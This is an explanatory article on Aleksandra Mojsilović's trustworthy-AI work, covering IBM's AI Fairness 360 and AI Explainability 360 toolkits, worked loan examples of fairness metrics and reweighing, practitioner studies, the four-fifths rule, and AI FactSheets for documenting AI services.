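# Aleksandra Mojsilović on trustworthy AI: fairness toolkits, AI FactSheets and Science for Social Good

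## Who is Aleksandra Mojsilović, and what does she say makes AI trustworthy?

Aleksandra (Saška) Mojsilović is a Serbian-American scientist known for her work on trustworthy AI, which people have good reason to rely on because it is fair, robust, explainable and documented. She spent 23 years at IBM Research and led its work in this area before moving to Google. The best-known results are two free software toolkits, AI Fairness 360 and AI Explainability 360, and the FactSheet, a document in which the supplier of an AI system states what the system is for and how well it works. Large teams made all three (the first paper on AI Explainability 360 has twenty authors), so most of what follows is collective work. Her clearest statements as sole author are a blog post and a magazine article, both from 2018.

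Mojsilović was born in Belgrade in 1968, received a doctorate in electrical engineering from the University of Belgrade in 1997, and worked at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey from 1998 to 2000. She specialised in signal processing, particularly of images. Her early papers, listed in the DBLP bibliography's *Aleksandra Mojsilovic*, include work on recognising liver disease from tissue texture in ultrasound scans and on the "vocabulary and grammar" of colour patterns. She joined IBM in 2000 and moved from images to business data, writing papers on sales forces, staffing and which employees were likely to resign. IBM made her an IBM Fellow, its highest technical honour, in 2014, and a year later she and her colleague Kush Varshney founded IBM Science for Social Good. Her papers on fairness, explanation and documentation date mostly from 2018 onwards. She left IBM in 2023. Neighborhood Trust,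 a financial-coaching nonprofit on whose board she sits, lists her current job in *Meet our team* as Senior Director of Research at Google.

### Four pillars

Mojsilović set out her argument in an August 2018 post on IBM's blog, which VentureBeat quoted at length. She began by noting that companies had no agreed way to create, train, test, deploy or evaluate AI services (functions that customers call over a network). It was also known that the systems could be biased, hard to explain and easy to attack, and she thought suppliers had to deal with all of this before anyone would trust them. She listed four things that trust rests on, which she called pillars.

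Fairness means a system does not contribute to the unfair treatment of particular groups. A lender's model is unfair if it turns down creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men. Robustness is resistance to attack and manipulation. An attacker might cause a model to mislabel a photograph by adding noise too faint to see. Explainability means people can understand how the system reaches its decisions, so that when a model refuses a loan, somebody at the bank can say why. Lineage is the record of how developers built, deployed and maintained the system, so that others can audit it. If a customer disputes a decision from last March, the bank should be able to find which version of the model made it and what data that version was trained on.

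"Trust can't be built on one pillar alone," Mojsilović wrote. She argued that people will not trust a fair system that cannot resist attack, or a secure one whose output they cannot understand. On this view, strength in one of the four pillars cannot make up for weakness in another. This is plausible for at least some pairs of pillars. An attacker who can change a model's outputs can make a fair model unfair, and an auditor without a record of the training data will struggle to confirm that the model was fair.

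The weakest-link rule is too strong as a general rule, though, and is better read as a rule for decisions that can hurt someone. A film recommendation, for example, doesn't need an audit trail. Her post introduced a larger team's proposal, which Arnold, Hind and colleagues (2018) set out in *FactSheets*. In the journal version a year later, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), fourteen authors including Mojsilović, allow that high accuracy alone may be enough in certain areas. They ask for more where the stakes are high, and name credit applications, judicial decisions and medical recommendations.

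Even if a supplier makes its system fair, robust and explainable, the customer sees only inputs and outputs and cannot tell this system from a worse one. So Mojsilović held that technical progress "will not be enough" unless suppliers can also measure how a system performs on each dimension and communicate the result. She compared the document she had in mind to nutrition labels on food, and thought it could give suppliers a competitive advantage, much as an Energy Star rating does for an efficient appliance.

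In her article *We need to build AI systems we can trust*, published in The Next Web in October 2018, Mojsilović partly blamed developers' habit of judging their systems mostly by accuracy, cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out parts of the data) and the ratio of cost to benefit. "We do not design, evaluate, and monitor for trust," she wrote. She wanted researchers to define each dimension of trust as a scientific objective, then make the tools for checking it part of the ordinary development process.

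The list had already changed by then. The October article names reliability, fairness, interpretability, robustness and safety, and leaves out lineage. IBM later settled on explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency and privacy. The argument includes no reason for having four pillars, or for choosing these four; they look like a working list of what worried people about AI at the time. The demand that suppliers meet several conditions at once and report on each stayed the same. Her published concerns are biased decisions, vulnerability to attack, opaque models, failure in unfamiliar conditions and poor documentation.

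### Safety as risk plus uncertainty

In the October article, Mojsilović explained safety by analogy with cars, which people drive because they trust the brakes to work when they press the pedal. In the FactSheets paper, Arnold and colleagues use a more precise definition from earlier work, in which safety means minimising both risk and epistemic uncertainty.

Risk is the average cost of a model's errors. A loss function $L$ puts a cost on each mistake, and the risk of a model $h$ is the expected loss over the distribution $p$ of cases it will face:

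$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,[L(h(x), y)]$$

Here $x$ is a case, $y$ the true answer and $h(x)$ the model's answer. Suppose a lender assigns a cost of 5 to approving a loan that goes bad and a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer. If the model approves 4 bad loans and refuses 10 good customers among 100 applicants, the estimated risk is (4 × 5 + 10 × 1) / 100, or 0.3 per applicant. This is an estimate because the lender has only a sample of applicants, not the whole distribution.

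Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing enough. In machine learning, its main source is a mismatch of unknown size between the data the model learned from and the data it should ideally have learned from. For example, our lender might open branches in another region, or a recession might begin. The figure of 0.3 described the old applicants, and the model may do much worse on the new ones. Nobody could tell this from the old test data. This kind of change in the data is called dataset shift.

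The definition is broader than it first seems, because Arnold and colleagues allow for ideal data that encodes social norms, policies or regulations and so can differ from the world as it is. Bias then counts as another mismatch, for example between the lending decisions a bank recorded and those a fair bank would have made, which makes fairness part of safety. Explainability is also part of safety, since a person who can read a model may spot a rule that reflects a quirk of the training data and would fail in use. Deliberate attacks fall under security instead.

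The paper also borrows four strategies from safety engineering to reduce the uncertainty: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Its example of inherently safe design is an interpretable model. Mojsilović suggested in The Next Web that developers could design AI to require human intervention when it meets a completely new situation, which would count as safe fail.

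This is a useful way to think, but its two halves are not equally practical. A developer can estimate risk from a test set but can't use it to tell how far real-world conditions will depart from it, and Arnold and colleagues knew of no standard for testing how sensitive a model is to dataset shift. Treating fairness as distance from an ideal also leaves open who chooses the ideal. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that some definitions of fairness provably conflict, so data alone can't determine which one to use.

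### Explanations for different people

IBM released AI Explainability 360 as open-source software in 2019. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes the first version, which had eight methods for producing explanations and two metrics for judging them. *AI Explainability 360* (2020), the team's later journal paper, lists ten methods. The 2019 paper's thesis is that no single kind of explanation suits everyone. Researchers had produced many techniques without precisely defining an explanation, which Arya and colleagues attribute to people wanting different things from one. A doctor may want to see earlier patients with the same diagnosis, a regulator wants to know how the whole system behaves, and a developer wants to know where the model's predictions are uncertain.

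Arya and colleagues answer with a taxonomy in the form of a small decision tree. The user first chooses between a static explanation and an interactive one, which allows follow-up questions, and then chooses whether to explain the data or the model. An explanation of a model can be local, covering a single prediction, or global, covering the model's overall behaviour. A global explanation can come from a directly interpretable model, which is simple enough to read, or from a post hoc method applied after training. The last branches determine whether the explanation uses similar examples, important features, a simpler stand-in model (a surrogate) or a picture. Arya and colleagues work through the example of a bank that uses a model to recommend loan decisions, and the toolkit's online tutorial adds a data scientist to the example.

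| Who asks | What they want to know | Path through the tree | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Is this recommendation justified? | static, model, local, post hoc, examples | ProtoDash |
| Rejected applicant | What would have changed the decision? | static, model, local, post hoc, features | Contrastive Explanations Method |
| Bank executive | Is the model reasonable overall? | static, model, global, post hoc, surrogate | ProfWeight |
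| Data scientist | How will the model behave once deployed? | static, model, global, directly interpretable | Boolean rules or logistic rule regression |

The loan officer in the paper is checking the approval of an applicant called Alice. ProtoDash searches the training data for a few people who resemble her and got the same result, and gives each a weight. If earlier officers wrote down reasons for their decisions, the bank can instead use TED (Teaching Explanations for Decisions), which learns the reasons along with the decisions and returns both for a new case, with the reason in the bank's own language. But TED predicts the reason just as it predicts the decision, so a plausible reason doesn't prove how the model reached its decision.

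For Bob, whose application failed, the Contrastive Explanations Method finds the smallest set of features in his file that would be enough to produce the same result. It also finds features missing from his file that would have changed the result, and these are what Bob can act on. The toolkit's version needs access to the model's internals, so Bob depends on the bank to run it and tell him the results. For the executive, ProfWeight uses a complex neural network to reweight the training examples, then retrains a simpler model on them. The executive can read the simpler model as an approximation of the original.

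For the data scientist, AI Explainability 360's credit tutorial uses anonymised records of American homeowners who applied for credit lines of $5,000 to $150,000. The task is to predict whether they will fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. The first method builds a rule from simple conditions, with a penalty for each extra condition. The resulting rule has two clauses. It predicts a bad risk if the applicant has an external risk score of 75 or less and no more than 17 satisfactory credit accounts, or a score of 72 or less and more than 17 such accounts. (A higher score is better, so applicants with more satisfactory accounts can pass with a slightly lower score.) This rule was right for 69.7% of the applicants held back for testing. The second method, logistic rule regression, adds up 36 weighted terms and was right for 72.6%, which was better than the neural network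 in the tutorial's other sections.

So on this dataset a readable model lost no accuracy, contrary to the common worry that accuracy requires a black box. The result may not carry over to images or free text, because the data here are tidy tables of credit records with 23 input columns. The two-clause rule is also less transparent than it looks, because the score it mostly relies on is itself a summary of other risk markers. An applicant who learns that she was rejected for a score of 71 still doesn't know why she got that score.

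Alice and Bob are also invented. The walk-through shows how someone would pick a method for them, though the authors say that in practice a data scientist would usually do this. It doesn't test whether a real loan officer catches more bad recommendations with ProtoDash than without it. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem that interpretability has no satisfactory quantitative definition and may never have one. The idea of fitting explanations to audiences has still lasted. In a later statement of its pillars, IBM asks for transparency "relevant to a variety of stakeholders with a variety of objectives".

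### Trust and trustworthiness

Mojsilović doesn't clearly separate what a system must be like to deserve trust from what people will actually trust. She writes that people won't trust a fair system that attackers can fool. This is a prediction about human behaviour, and it may well be false. People often rely on insecure and badly tested products, usually because they don't know about the flaws or because the product is cheap, and they also refuse good ones. Trust is a person's attitude and trustworthiness is a property of the thing trusted, so either can exist without the other.

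The business-technology publisher Cutter quotes the Federation of German Industries, which argued to the European Commission that even a minimal extra benefit or cost saving could be enough to make consumers use less trustworthy AI, just as people who say they care about privacy give their data away. As Cutter notes, the federation was arguing against new regulation, so it had an interest in the conclusion. It was also talking about use, and people can use a system without trusting it much. Still, the argument weakens the commercial half of Mojsilović's case, which depends on customers rewarding the suppliers who do better on the pillars. Customers won't do that if a small discount matters more to them than a good fairness record.

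A different complaint is that the pillars are the wrong kind of thing, because trust is a human property and not a technical one. That was the recurring message at a conference of the Notre Dame–IBM Tech Ethics Lab, summarised in *Raise the Bar 2025* (Berger and McDermott, 2025). In this view, security, transparency and auditability were "critical ingredients" but insufficient, and real trust grew out of leadership and organisational culture. The summary reports speakers' opinions, so it is weak evidence about where trust comes from, but the view does fit a common experience. Most airline passengers could not read a maintenance log, and they board because they believe that somebody competent reads it and would get into trouble for ignoring it.

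The FactSheets paper offers grounds for a reply to this objection. Arnold and colleagues concede that scholars do not agree on which traits make a person, or an algorithm, worthy of trust, so they don't need the pillars to be a theory of trust. They claim that technical progress on safety and security is necessary but not sufficient, and that standardised, public measurement must accompany it. On that reading, measurement is meant to connect trust with trustworthiness, which the objection separates. A customer who can compare error rates across age groups, or see that nobody tested the service against attack, has grounds to trust one system and refuse another. Lowering trust in bad systems would count as a success for documentation just as much as raising trust in good ones.

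This seems to me the best version of the view, and it is narrower than the paper's title, which refers to increasing trust without qualification. It also depends on customers being able to believe the figures. Arnold and colleagues warned that suppliers who choose their own metrics and test conditions may choose ones that flatter the product. They proposed fixing both in precise common standards, which did not exist in 2019, so that customers could repeat the tests themselves.

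## How does AI Fairness 360 measure and reduce bias, and does it help in practice?

AI Fairness 360 is a free software library for checking whether a model or dataset favours some groups of people over others, and for reducing that bias. It deals with only one of Mojsilović's four pillars, fairness. IBM released it in September 2018 and, as VentureBeat reported, announced it together with a commercial cloud service that scanned companies' models for bias. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes the first version, which had 71 metrics and nine algorithms for reducing bias. The team took the algorithms from earlier research papers and put them behind one interface, modelled on a Python library that most data scientists already know, so that users could compare several methods on the same data. Most earlier fairness libraries could measure bias but not reduce it.

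The paper lists its 18 authors alphabetically and doesn't specify what each contributed. Mojsilović was head of AI foundations at IBM Research at the time, so she probably did more leading than programming. The code's history fits this. Samuel Hoffman made 160 of the 358 recorded changes, according to Ecosyste.ms' *aif360*, a page of statistics on the project, and Mojsilović is not among the 30 most active accounts.

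### Three measures and a loan example

A user first tells the software which column holds the protected attribute (a personal trait, such as race or gender, by which decisions are checked for unequal treatment), which group has the advantage, and which outcome is favourable. Write $\hat{Y}=1$ for a favourable decision, $Y=1$ for a person who merits one, and $A=d$ or $A=a$ for membership of the disadvantaged or advantaged group. Three of the most common measures are then:

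$$\text{statistical parity difference} = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=d) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a)$$

$$\text{disparate impact ratio} = \frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=d)}{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a)}$$

$$\text{equal opportunity difference} = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=d) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a)$$

The first two compare how often each group gets the favourable outcome, regardless of who deserved it. The third makes the same comparison only among people who deserved it. When the groups' rates are equal, the differences are 0 and the ratio is 1.

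Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply for loans, and the bank approves 30 of the men and 15 of the women. The approval rates are 60% and 30%, so the statistical parity difference is −0.30 and the disparate impact ratio is 0.50. For the equal opportunity difference we also need to know who would have repaid. Say that 40 of the men and 20 of the women would have, and that the bank approved 28 of those men and 14 of those women. That is 70% of each group, so the equal opportunity difference is 0. The same 100 decisions look very unequal by two measures and perfectly equal by the third. (A real bank would struggle to work out the third, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.)

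### Reweighing

Reweighing is the simplest of the nine algorithms. It leaves every record as it was and changes how much each one counts in training. Each combination of group and outcome gets the weight

$$w = \frac{P(\text{group}) \times P(\text{outcome})}{P(\text{group and outcome})}$$

The top of the fraction is how common the combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is. In the loan example, half the applicants are men and 45% of all applicants got a loan, so approved men would make up 22.5% of the data if sex and approval were unrelated. They actually make up 30%, so each gets a weight of 0.75.

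| Applicants | Number | Calculation | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved men | 30 | 0.5 × 0.45 / 0.30 | 0.75 | 22.5 |
| Refused men | 20 | 0.5 × 0.55 / 0.20 | 1.375 | 27.5 |
| Approved women | 15 | 0.5 × 0.45 / 0.15 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| Refused women | 35 | 0.5 × 0.55 / 0.35 | about 0.786 | 27.5 |

Both groups now have a weighted approval rate of 45%.

A model trained on these data may still treat men and women unequally, because the weights remove the link between gender and outcome but leave the links between gender and everything else. Suppose the bank had approved every applicant who earned more than $40,000 and refused the rest. In the weighted data, all the high earners are still approved and all the low earners refused, so a model that uses income will learn the old rule. If next year's applicants have similar incomes, it will again approve about 60% of the men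 and 30% of the women. Reweighing has more effect when the old decisions were partly arbitrary or prejudiced, for example when loan officers refused women whose files looked just like those of women they approved. The extra weight on the approved women then makes the model more likely to approve anyone with such a file.

One of the more impressive results in the toolkit paper describes the data before and after weighting, not the decisions of a model. On held-back records from a US census dataset, reweighing moved the statistical parity difference between women and men from −0.2021 to −0.0119.

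### Before, during or after training

Reweighing is a form of pre-processing, which changes the data before training. Its main advantage is that it works with any kind of model. An organisation that publishes data can also correct them once, before anyone else trains on them. However, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that pre-processing methods often lack strong guarantees about how much accuracy the final model will lose.

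In-processing changes the training itself. In adversarial debiasing, one of the toolkit's two in-processing methods, a classifier learns to predict the outcome while a second model, the adversary, learns to predict each person's protected attribute from the classifier's predictions. Training rewards the classifier for accuracy and penalises it when the adversary predicts well. Optimising for both aims at once can often produce a better compromise between them. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It proposes a new pre-processing method, but in its own tests two in-processing methods tended to lose less accuracy for the same gain in fairness. However, developers can only use in-processing if they control training.

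Post-processing changes the decisions of a finished model. One such method, reject option classification, changes decisions close to the cut-off, where the model is least sure. If the bank approves scores above 0.5, the method might take everyone between 0.4 and 0.6, approve the women and refuse the men. The model doesn't need retraining, so post-processing may be the only choice for a company that rents its model. However, this method makes the decision depend explicitly on the applicant's gender, which discrimination law may forbid.

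### What the 2018 experiments found

Bellamy and colleagues tested all nine algorithms on three public datasets. Adult Census Income has 45,222 records and is used to predict who earns more than $50,000. German Credit has 1,000 records of good and bad credit risks. COMPAS has 6,167 records of American defendants and is used to predict who will reoffend. Their classifiers were logistic regression, random forests and a neural network. They randomly split each dataset into 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing, and repeated this 25 times.

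On the census data, with race as the protected attribute, two pre-processing methods, reweighing and optimised pre-processing, made the predictions clearly fairer "without much penalty in accuracy". Reject option classification also improved fairness a good deal but significantly reduced accuracy, and the team called it brittle. Two other post-processing methods changed little in either direction. Results on COMPAS were more mixed, and those on German Credit varied so much from one random split to the next that it is hard to conclude anything. The paper shows the accuracy losses only in charts.

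These results reasonably demonstrate that the software works and that the choice of method matters. They date from 2018, so they are of little use for judging newer methods. They also come from benchmark datasets, where researchers treat the recorded outcomes as correct and no real decisions, such as loan approvals, depend on the results.

A fairness score can also improve without anyone being better off. In the loan example, the bank could reach perfect statistical parity by cutting approvals for men from 30 to 15. The difference would be 0 and the ratio 1, but no more women would get loans. This is called levelling down. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) cites a study of image and language tasks in which methods improved fairness by harming the best-off group without helping the worst-off. Oracle's *Release Notes* (2025) for a rival library record an April 2024 change to avoid such solutions.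 Anyone using AI Fairness 360 should therefore check each group's approval rate as well as the gap.

### What practitioners do with the toolkit

In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) recruited practitioners who had met fairness problems in their jobs but had never used a fairness toolkit. Eleven completed the study. Each received records of about 650 pupils at Portuguese secondary schools and built a model to predict which pupils needed extra tutoring. In an hour-long interview, they then explored AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, a competing toolkit that began at Microsoft, before choosing one and trying to apply it while thinking aloud. The researchers also ran an anonymous survey, in which 56 people completed at least one section and 21 completed all of it.

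Nine of the eleven assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such features. None of the seven considered whether other columns might reveal the same information. Removing or ignoring sensitive features is called "fairness through unawareness". *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal, 2024) explains that it fails because a model can infer gender or ethnicity from the remaining features. In the loan example, too, a bank that ignored gender and decided on income alone would still approve twice as many men.

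The toolkits also influenced what participants tried to predict. Of the seven participants who had set out to predict a number, such as a grade, five switched to predicting a category after seeing that both toolkits supported this better. Most copied code from the example notebooks, and only one thought through what the choice of metric or sensitive feature would mean. Lack of time was part of the reason. In a survey question answered by 24 people, 14 said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem at work.

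The study had only eleven participants, recruited partly through the researchers' personal contacts, and an hour is little time to learn unfamiliar software. But a good interface could have warned them about these errors, and since they had experience with fairness problems, a typical developer might well do worse.

More recent studies had similar findings. In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) examined 204 public code repositories that used at least one of 13 fairness libraries, including AI Fairness 360. Some were learning exercises and others dealt with real problems in law, business and healthcare. In 4,212 comments and bug reports on the libraries themselves, users struggled to install them, to work out what fairness meant in their setting, and to check the result after applying a method. In *Software Fairness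 Testing in Practice*, de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people on four AI projects at a South American software company. The interviewees mostly improvised their testing. They varied skin tones in test images, balanced their datasets and checked general accuracy scores. Several complained of a lack of suitable tools, although IBM had published one almost six years earlier. The study covered only one company, and its projects included sign-language translation and facial recognition, for which AI Fairness 360 was not a natural fit.

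Even careful use of AI Fairness 360 gives only a partial check of a model. *RISED* (2026), which proposes a broader evaluation method for high-stakes systems, reports a parity difference of 0.086 from a Fairlearn audit of one model. The audit did not test whether decisions would change if the inputs shifted slightly or the cut-off moved, and the paper describes AI Fairness 360 as having the same limitation.

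There is good evidence that the algorithms can improve fairness scores on benchmark data, and fairly good evidence that people often misuse the toolkits. None of these studies followed a deployed system to see whether people received fairer decisions.

### The toolkit today

IBM no longer runs the project alone. In September 2020 LF AI (2020), a foundation for open-source AI, took on AI Fairness 360 as an incubation project, along with AI Explainability 360 and a toolkit for defending models against attack. Version 0.6.1, released on 8 April 2024 according to piwheels' *aif360*, was still the latest on the Python package index PyPI in October 2026. Ecosyste.ms counted 210 open issues and only two code changes in a year.

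People still use AI Fairness 360. Around September 2025 it had about 21,600 downloads a month (a count that includes automated installations). It also had 2,641 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, up from about 1,600 when Deng and colleagues wrote. It has outlasted most similar tools. Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, studied 61 of them and found that 53% became inactive within three years. The lack of updates matters little for the formulas, which are arithmetic, but more for the algorithms, some of which rely on particular versions of other software.

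### When the measures conflict

Fairness measures conflict in the loan example. The bank approved 70% of creditworthy applicants among both men and women. About 93% of the approved applicants in each group would repay (28 of 30 men and 14 of 15 women). But the bank also approved 2 of the 10 men who would not repay, or 20%, and only 1 of the 30 women who would not repay, or about 3%.

The bank can fix this only by giving up one of the other two equalities. As long as men and women repay at different rates, all three can hold at once only if the bank never makes a bad loan. The public dispute over COMPAS was about this kind of choice. The news organisation ProPublica and the software's maker, Northpointe, used different measures of fairness.

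Bellamy and colleagues accept this point and say it is why the toolkit has so many metrics. They argue that no single metric suits every context, and that users must choose based on their knowledge of the subject and their view of the world. The four metrics in their experiments tended to move together, so the conflict may be milder in practice than in theory. This is only partly reassuring, because the sharpest conflicts involve metrics of how reliable the approvals are, and the experiments included none of these.

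The larger problem is that users may struggle to choose a metric. Early designs of the toolkit's online demonstration asked visitors to pick a dataset, protected attributes and a metric, which overwhelmed even people familiar with AI. The team simplified it to show five metrics at once. Having 71 metrics available also makes it easy to report whichever one looks best. The best defence is to choose a metric and record the reasons before seeing the results.

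### The 80% rule

Many people compare the disparate impact ratio with a threshold of 0.8. The number comes from US employment practice, where it is a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the rule to California in 1972, where by one participant's account it was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. Federal agencies adopted it in 1978 to decide which of many cases deserved attention, and explained that it was "not intended as a legal definition".

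Watkins and Chen object that computer scientists turned this screening device into a test of discrimination and called it "disparate impact", the name of a whole body of law. In a disparate impact case, a court looks at the right comparison population, statistical significance, the cause of the gap, and whether the employer had a business need and no less discriminatory alternative. One federal court has held that passing the 80% test was not a sufficient defence. Disparate impact law has spread to other fields without the 80% rule, and the main US fair-lending regulations do not mention it. The ratio of 0.50 in the loan example is a good reason to investigate, but 0.8 has no special standing in lending.

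The threshold is also a poor statistical test because it ignores sample size. If an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.6, but chance could easily explain the gap. If it hires 50,000 of 100,000 men and 42,000 of 100,000 women, the ratio is 0.84, which passes, even though chance could not plausibly explain the gap.

The criticism applies more to the cut-off and the name than to the ratio. AI Fairness 360 defines disparate impact as a ratio with an ideal value of 1, and a bank can track it from month to month without making any legal claim. But the online demonstration uses colour to mark a range of values as fair, and a user in a hurry could mistake that for a final judgement.

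### Whether the system should exist

All of these measures compare how a decision affects different groups, without considering whether it should be made at all. A school could use AI Fairness 360 to ration tutoring equally between boys and girls, but nothing in the output would prompt it to consider hiring more tutors or letting teachers choose who gets tutoring. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their study had this limitation, and suggest that toolkits should prompt developers to ask "should we build ML in the first place?"

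Bellamy and colleagues at IBM acknowledge that their metrics concern who receives which benefits and "clearly do not capture the full scope of fairness". IBM also advises using the toolkit only for allocation or risk-assessment problems with well-defined protected attributes. This is a sound defence of the software, since no formula could capture everything fairness involves. The scores can still be useful, because a bad one can give an organisation a reason to withdraw a system. The danger is that organisations can easily present a good score as approval of the whole system.

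### Models that write text

The formulas need a group, a favourable outcome and, for equal opportunity, a correct answer. A bank that uses a language model to approve or refuse loans has all of these, so it can calculate the measures as before. It can also change only the applicant's gender in the text and see whether the decision changes.

Open-ended writing has no favourable outcome to count, so evaluators have to define one. Since March 2025, for instance, Oracle's library has measured whether a language model produces more toxic text about one group than another. If a classifier flags 6% of the texts about one group and 2% of those about another, the gap is 4 percentage points, which is the statistical parity difference again, with "not toxic" as the favourable outcome. But the result depends on the classifier, which may itself be biased, and covers only the harm that the classifier is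 designed to detect. A toxicity classifier would probably not flag an example given by Kheya and colleagues, in which Google's Bard wrote that boys want to achieve goals and make a difference while girls want love and affection.

The methods for reducing bias are harder to apply to language models. Reweighing needs a table that gives a group and an outcome for every record, and the text used to train a language model has neither. Bellamy and colleagues designed the software to let others add support for unstructured data such as text, but they built and tested it with tables. Newer projects have taken up much of this work, and Mim and colleagues found that interest in tools for testing language models surged between 2023 and 2024.

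## What is an AI FactSheet, and has it made AI more transparent?

An AI FactSheet is a document in which the supplier of an AI model or service states its purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage. The supplier could also include the fairness scores described above. Since the first proposal in 2018, IBM and at least one US county have used the idea, and most people interviewed about their FactSheets liked them. There is no good evidence yet that a FactSheet has stopped anyone from buying or using a bad system.

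### Declarations of conformity

The proposal adapts the supplier's declaration of conformity, a supplier's written assurance, backed by evidence, that a product meets stated requirements. Companies in telecommunications and transport use such declarations. They are often voluntary, and the supplier runs the tests itself. Mandatory certification is stricter because an outside body must do the testing. In the United States, many manufacturers can vouch for their own consumer products, but a maker of children's products must use a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission accepts.

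The comparison is imperfect because a company that declares conformity needs a standard to conform to, such as a limit on radio interference. Without agreed standards for AI, a supplier could describe its tests but couldn't declare that the service had passed. Arnold and colleagues expected standards to follow, after which a FactSheet could cite a test protocol instead of describing the test. Until then, a FactSheet is closer to the nutrition label in Mojsilović's comparison, which lists a food's sugar content without certifying that the food is healthy.

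### Why document the whole service?

Other researchers had similar ideas at about the same time. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, which record where a dataset came from, its possible biases and its suggested uses. Shortly after the first FactSheets paper appeared, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which describe what a trained model is for and how well it performs under various conditions.

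Arnold and colleagues chose to document the finished service because that is what customers deal with. A service that translates speech may use one model to transcribe the audio, another to translate the text and a third to read out the result, and the customer sees none of them. Customers also tend to know less than suppliers, because data scientists build the service and the software developers who use it may not know what to ask.

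The remaining reason is that a service can be unsafe even when each of its models is safe on its own. The translation model might do well on the clean written text its developers tested, but badly on the slightly garbled transcripts it receives from the first model. Someone who read a separate model card for each would probably miss this. A service can also be safer than one of its models, for example if it catches a weak model's mistakes before they reach the customer.

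FactSheets, datasheets and model cards are compatible, and a supplier can attach a datasheet for each dataset to its FactSheet. IBM later wrote FactSheets for single models too, which made them harder to distinguish from model cards.

### A fictitious fingerprint service

The 2018 version of the paper includes a completed FactSheet for an imaginary company that verifies fingerprints for makers of electronic locks. A call-centre employee types in a seven-digit number and touches a sensor, and the service checks whether the print matches the one on file.

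| Group of items | What the supplier describes | The fingerprint company's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended use, users, past applications | Access control; tested only on call-centre employees |
| Performance | Test data, metrics, results, outside tests | Equal error rate of 3.7%; 0.44 seconds per match; no outside tests |
| Safety | Known harms, bias checks, explanations, behaviour on new data | Worse for manual workers and children; no explanations; very poor with other types of sensor |
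| Security | Possible attacks, unsuitable uses, data protection | Passed tests against two kinds of attack; unsuitable for criminal investigations, but no procedure prevents this |
| Lineage | Training data, training method, updates | Public fingerprint databases; training method "Proprietary" |

The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where the service wrongly accepts impostors as often as it wrongly rejects the right people. A lock maker could choose a stricter setting, such as the one where no impostor in the test got in, but there the service rejected 12.4% of genuine attempts. A customer who saw only the 3.7% equal error rate would not expect so many rejections.

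The fairness answers show why it matters to read the whole document. The company reports no systematic difference in performance between groups, but it tested only its own employees and other office workers in the building. Elsewhere it admits that the service works less well for people with a history of manual labour. Both answers may be true, but a construction firm that read only the one about fairness could lock out its own builders.

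The authors invented these answers, so the example shows what a candid FactSheet could reveal but not how candid real suppliers would be.

### Why test results stay in

Under the proposal, a supplier may add test results to a FactSheet but never remove them. This makes it harder to run many tests and keep only the flattering results. Suppose the fingerprint company tests its service on 200 builders and the service rejects 60 of them. Once that result is in the FactSheet, it stays there, however well a later test on office workers goes.

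The rule can't make the company record the test. Automatic recording would help. Arnold and colleagues expected software to fill in most of a FactSheet during development, though mainly because filling it in by hand is laborious.

Any change to the service requires a new version of the FactSheet, and the old version stays as it was. Test results describe only the version that the supplier tested. The fingerprint company plans to retrain its model on customers' images for version 1.8, which may raise or lower the error rate. If the company overwrote the old document, an auditor investigating why a lock refused somebody last year would be reading about the wrong model. The people who run the service can also compare its current error rate with the recorded one and notice when it gets worse.

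### The seven-step method

The original paper listed questions but offered little advice on how to answer them. Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020), in *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, described a method they had developed while documenting nearly two dozen models, for tasks that ranged from translation to forecasting crop yields. Mojsilović was one of the five authors. A small team inside the organisation runs the process:

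1. Interview the people who will read the FactSheet. If one of them checks models before release, the team asks what decisions she makes and how much data science she knows.
2. Interview the people who have the facts. A data scientist might be asked what she did while building the model that nobody else knows about.
3. Write a template, which is the list of questions that each FactSheet will answer.
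4. Fill in the template as a trial, to find obvious problems.
5. Have the data scientists and others who know the facts fill it in properly.
6. Ask readers to go through the result item by item, as if using it for their work, and point out what is missing, unnecessary or confusing.
7. Repeat the process for other readers, such as regulators or sales staff.

The main lesson was that "one size does not fit all". A FactSheet in a regulated industry may run to a hundred pages or more, while a startup selling a tool that detects the mood of a text may need to describe little beyond the tool's purpose, inputs and outputs. Richards and colleagues also found that model developers struggled to imagine what readers needed, and that readers might not know either until someone helped them think about it.

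Their example is a model that detects objects in photographs. IBM offered it in a public catalogue, with a FactSheet built around ten questions for developers, such as what the model is for and when it performs poorly. Suppose a city uses the model to sort residents' photos of graffiti and broken glass and send out repair crews. The city's ethics board would want to know whether someone could trace a photo to the phone's owner. It might also ask whether damage is harder to detect in crowded streets, so that more repairs go to richer areas. A developer choosing a model from a catalogue has little reason to ask either question.

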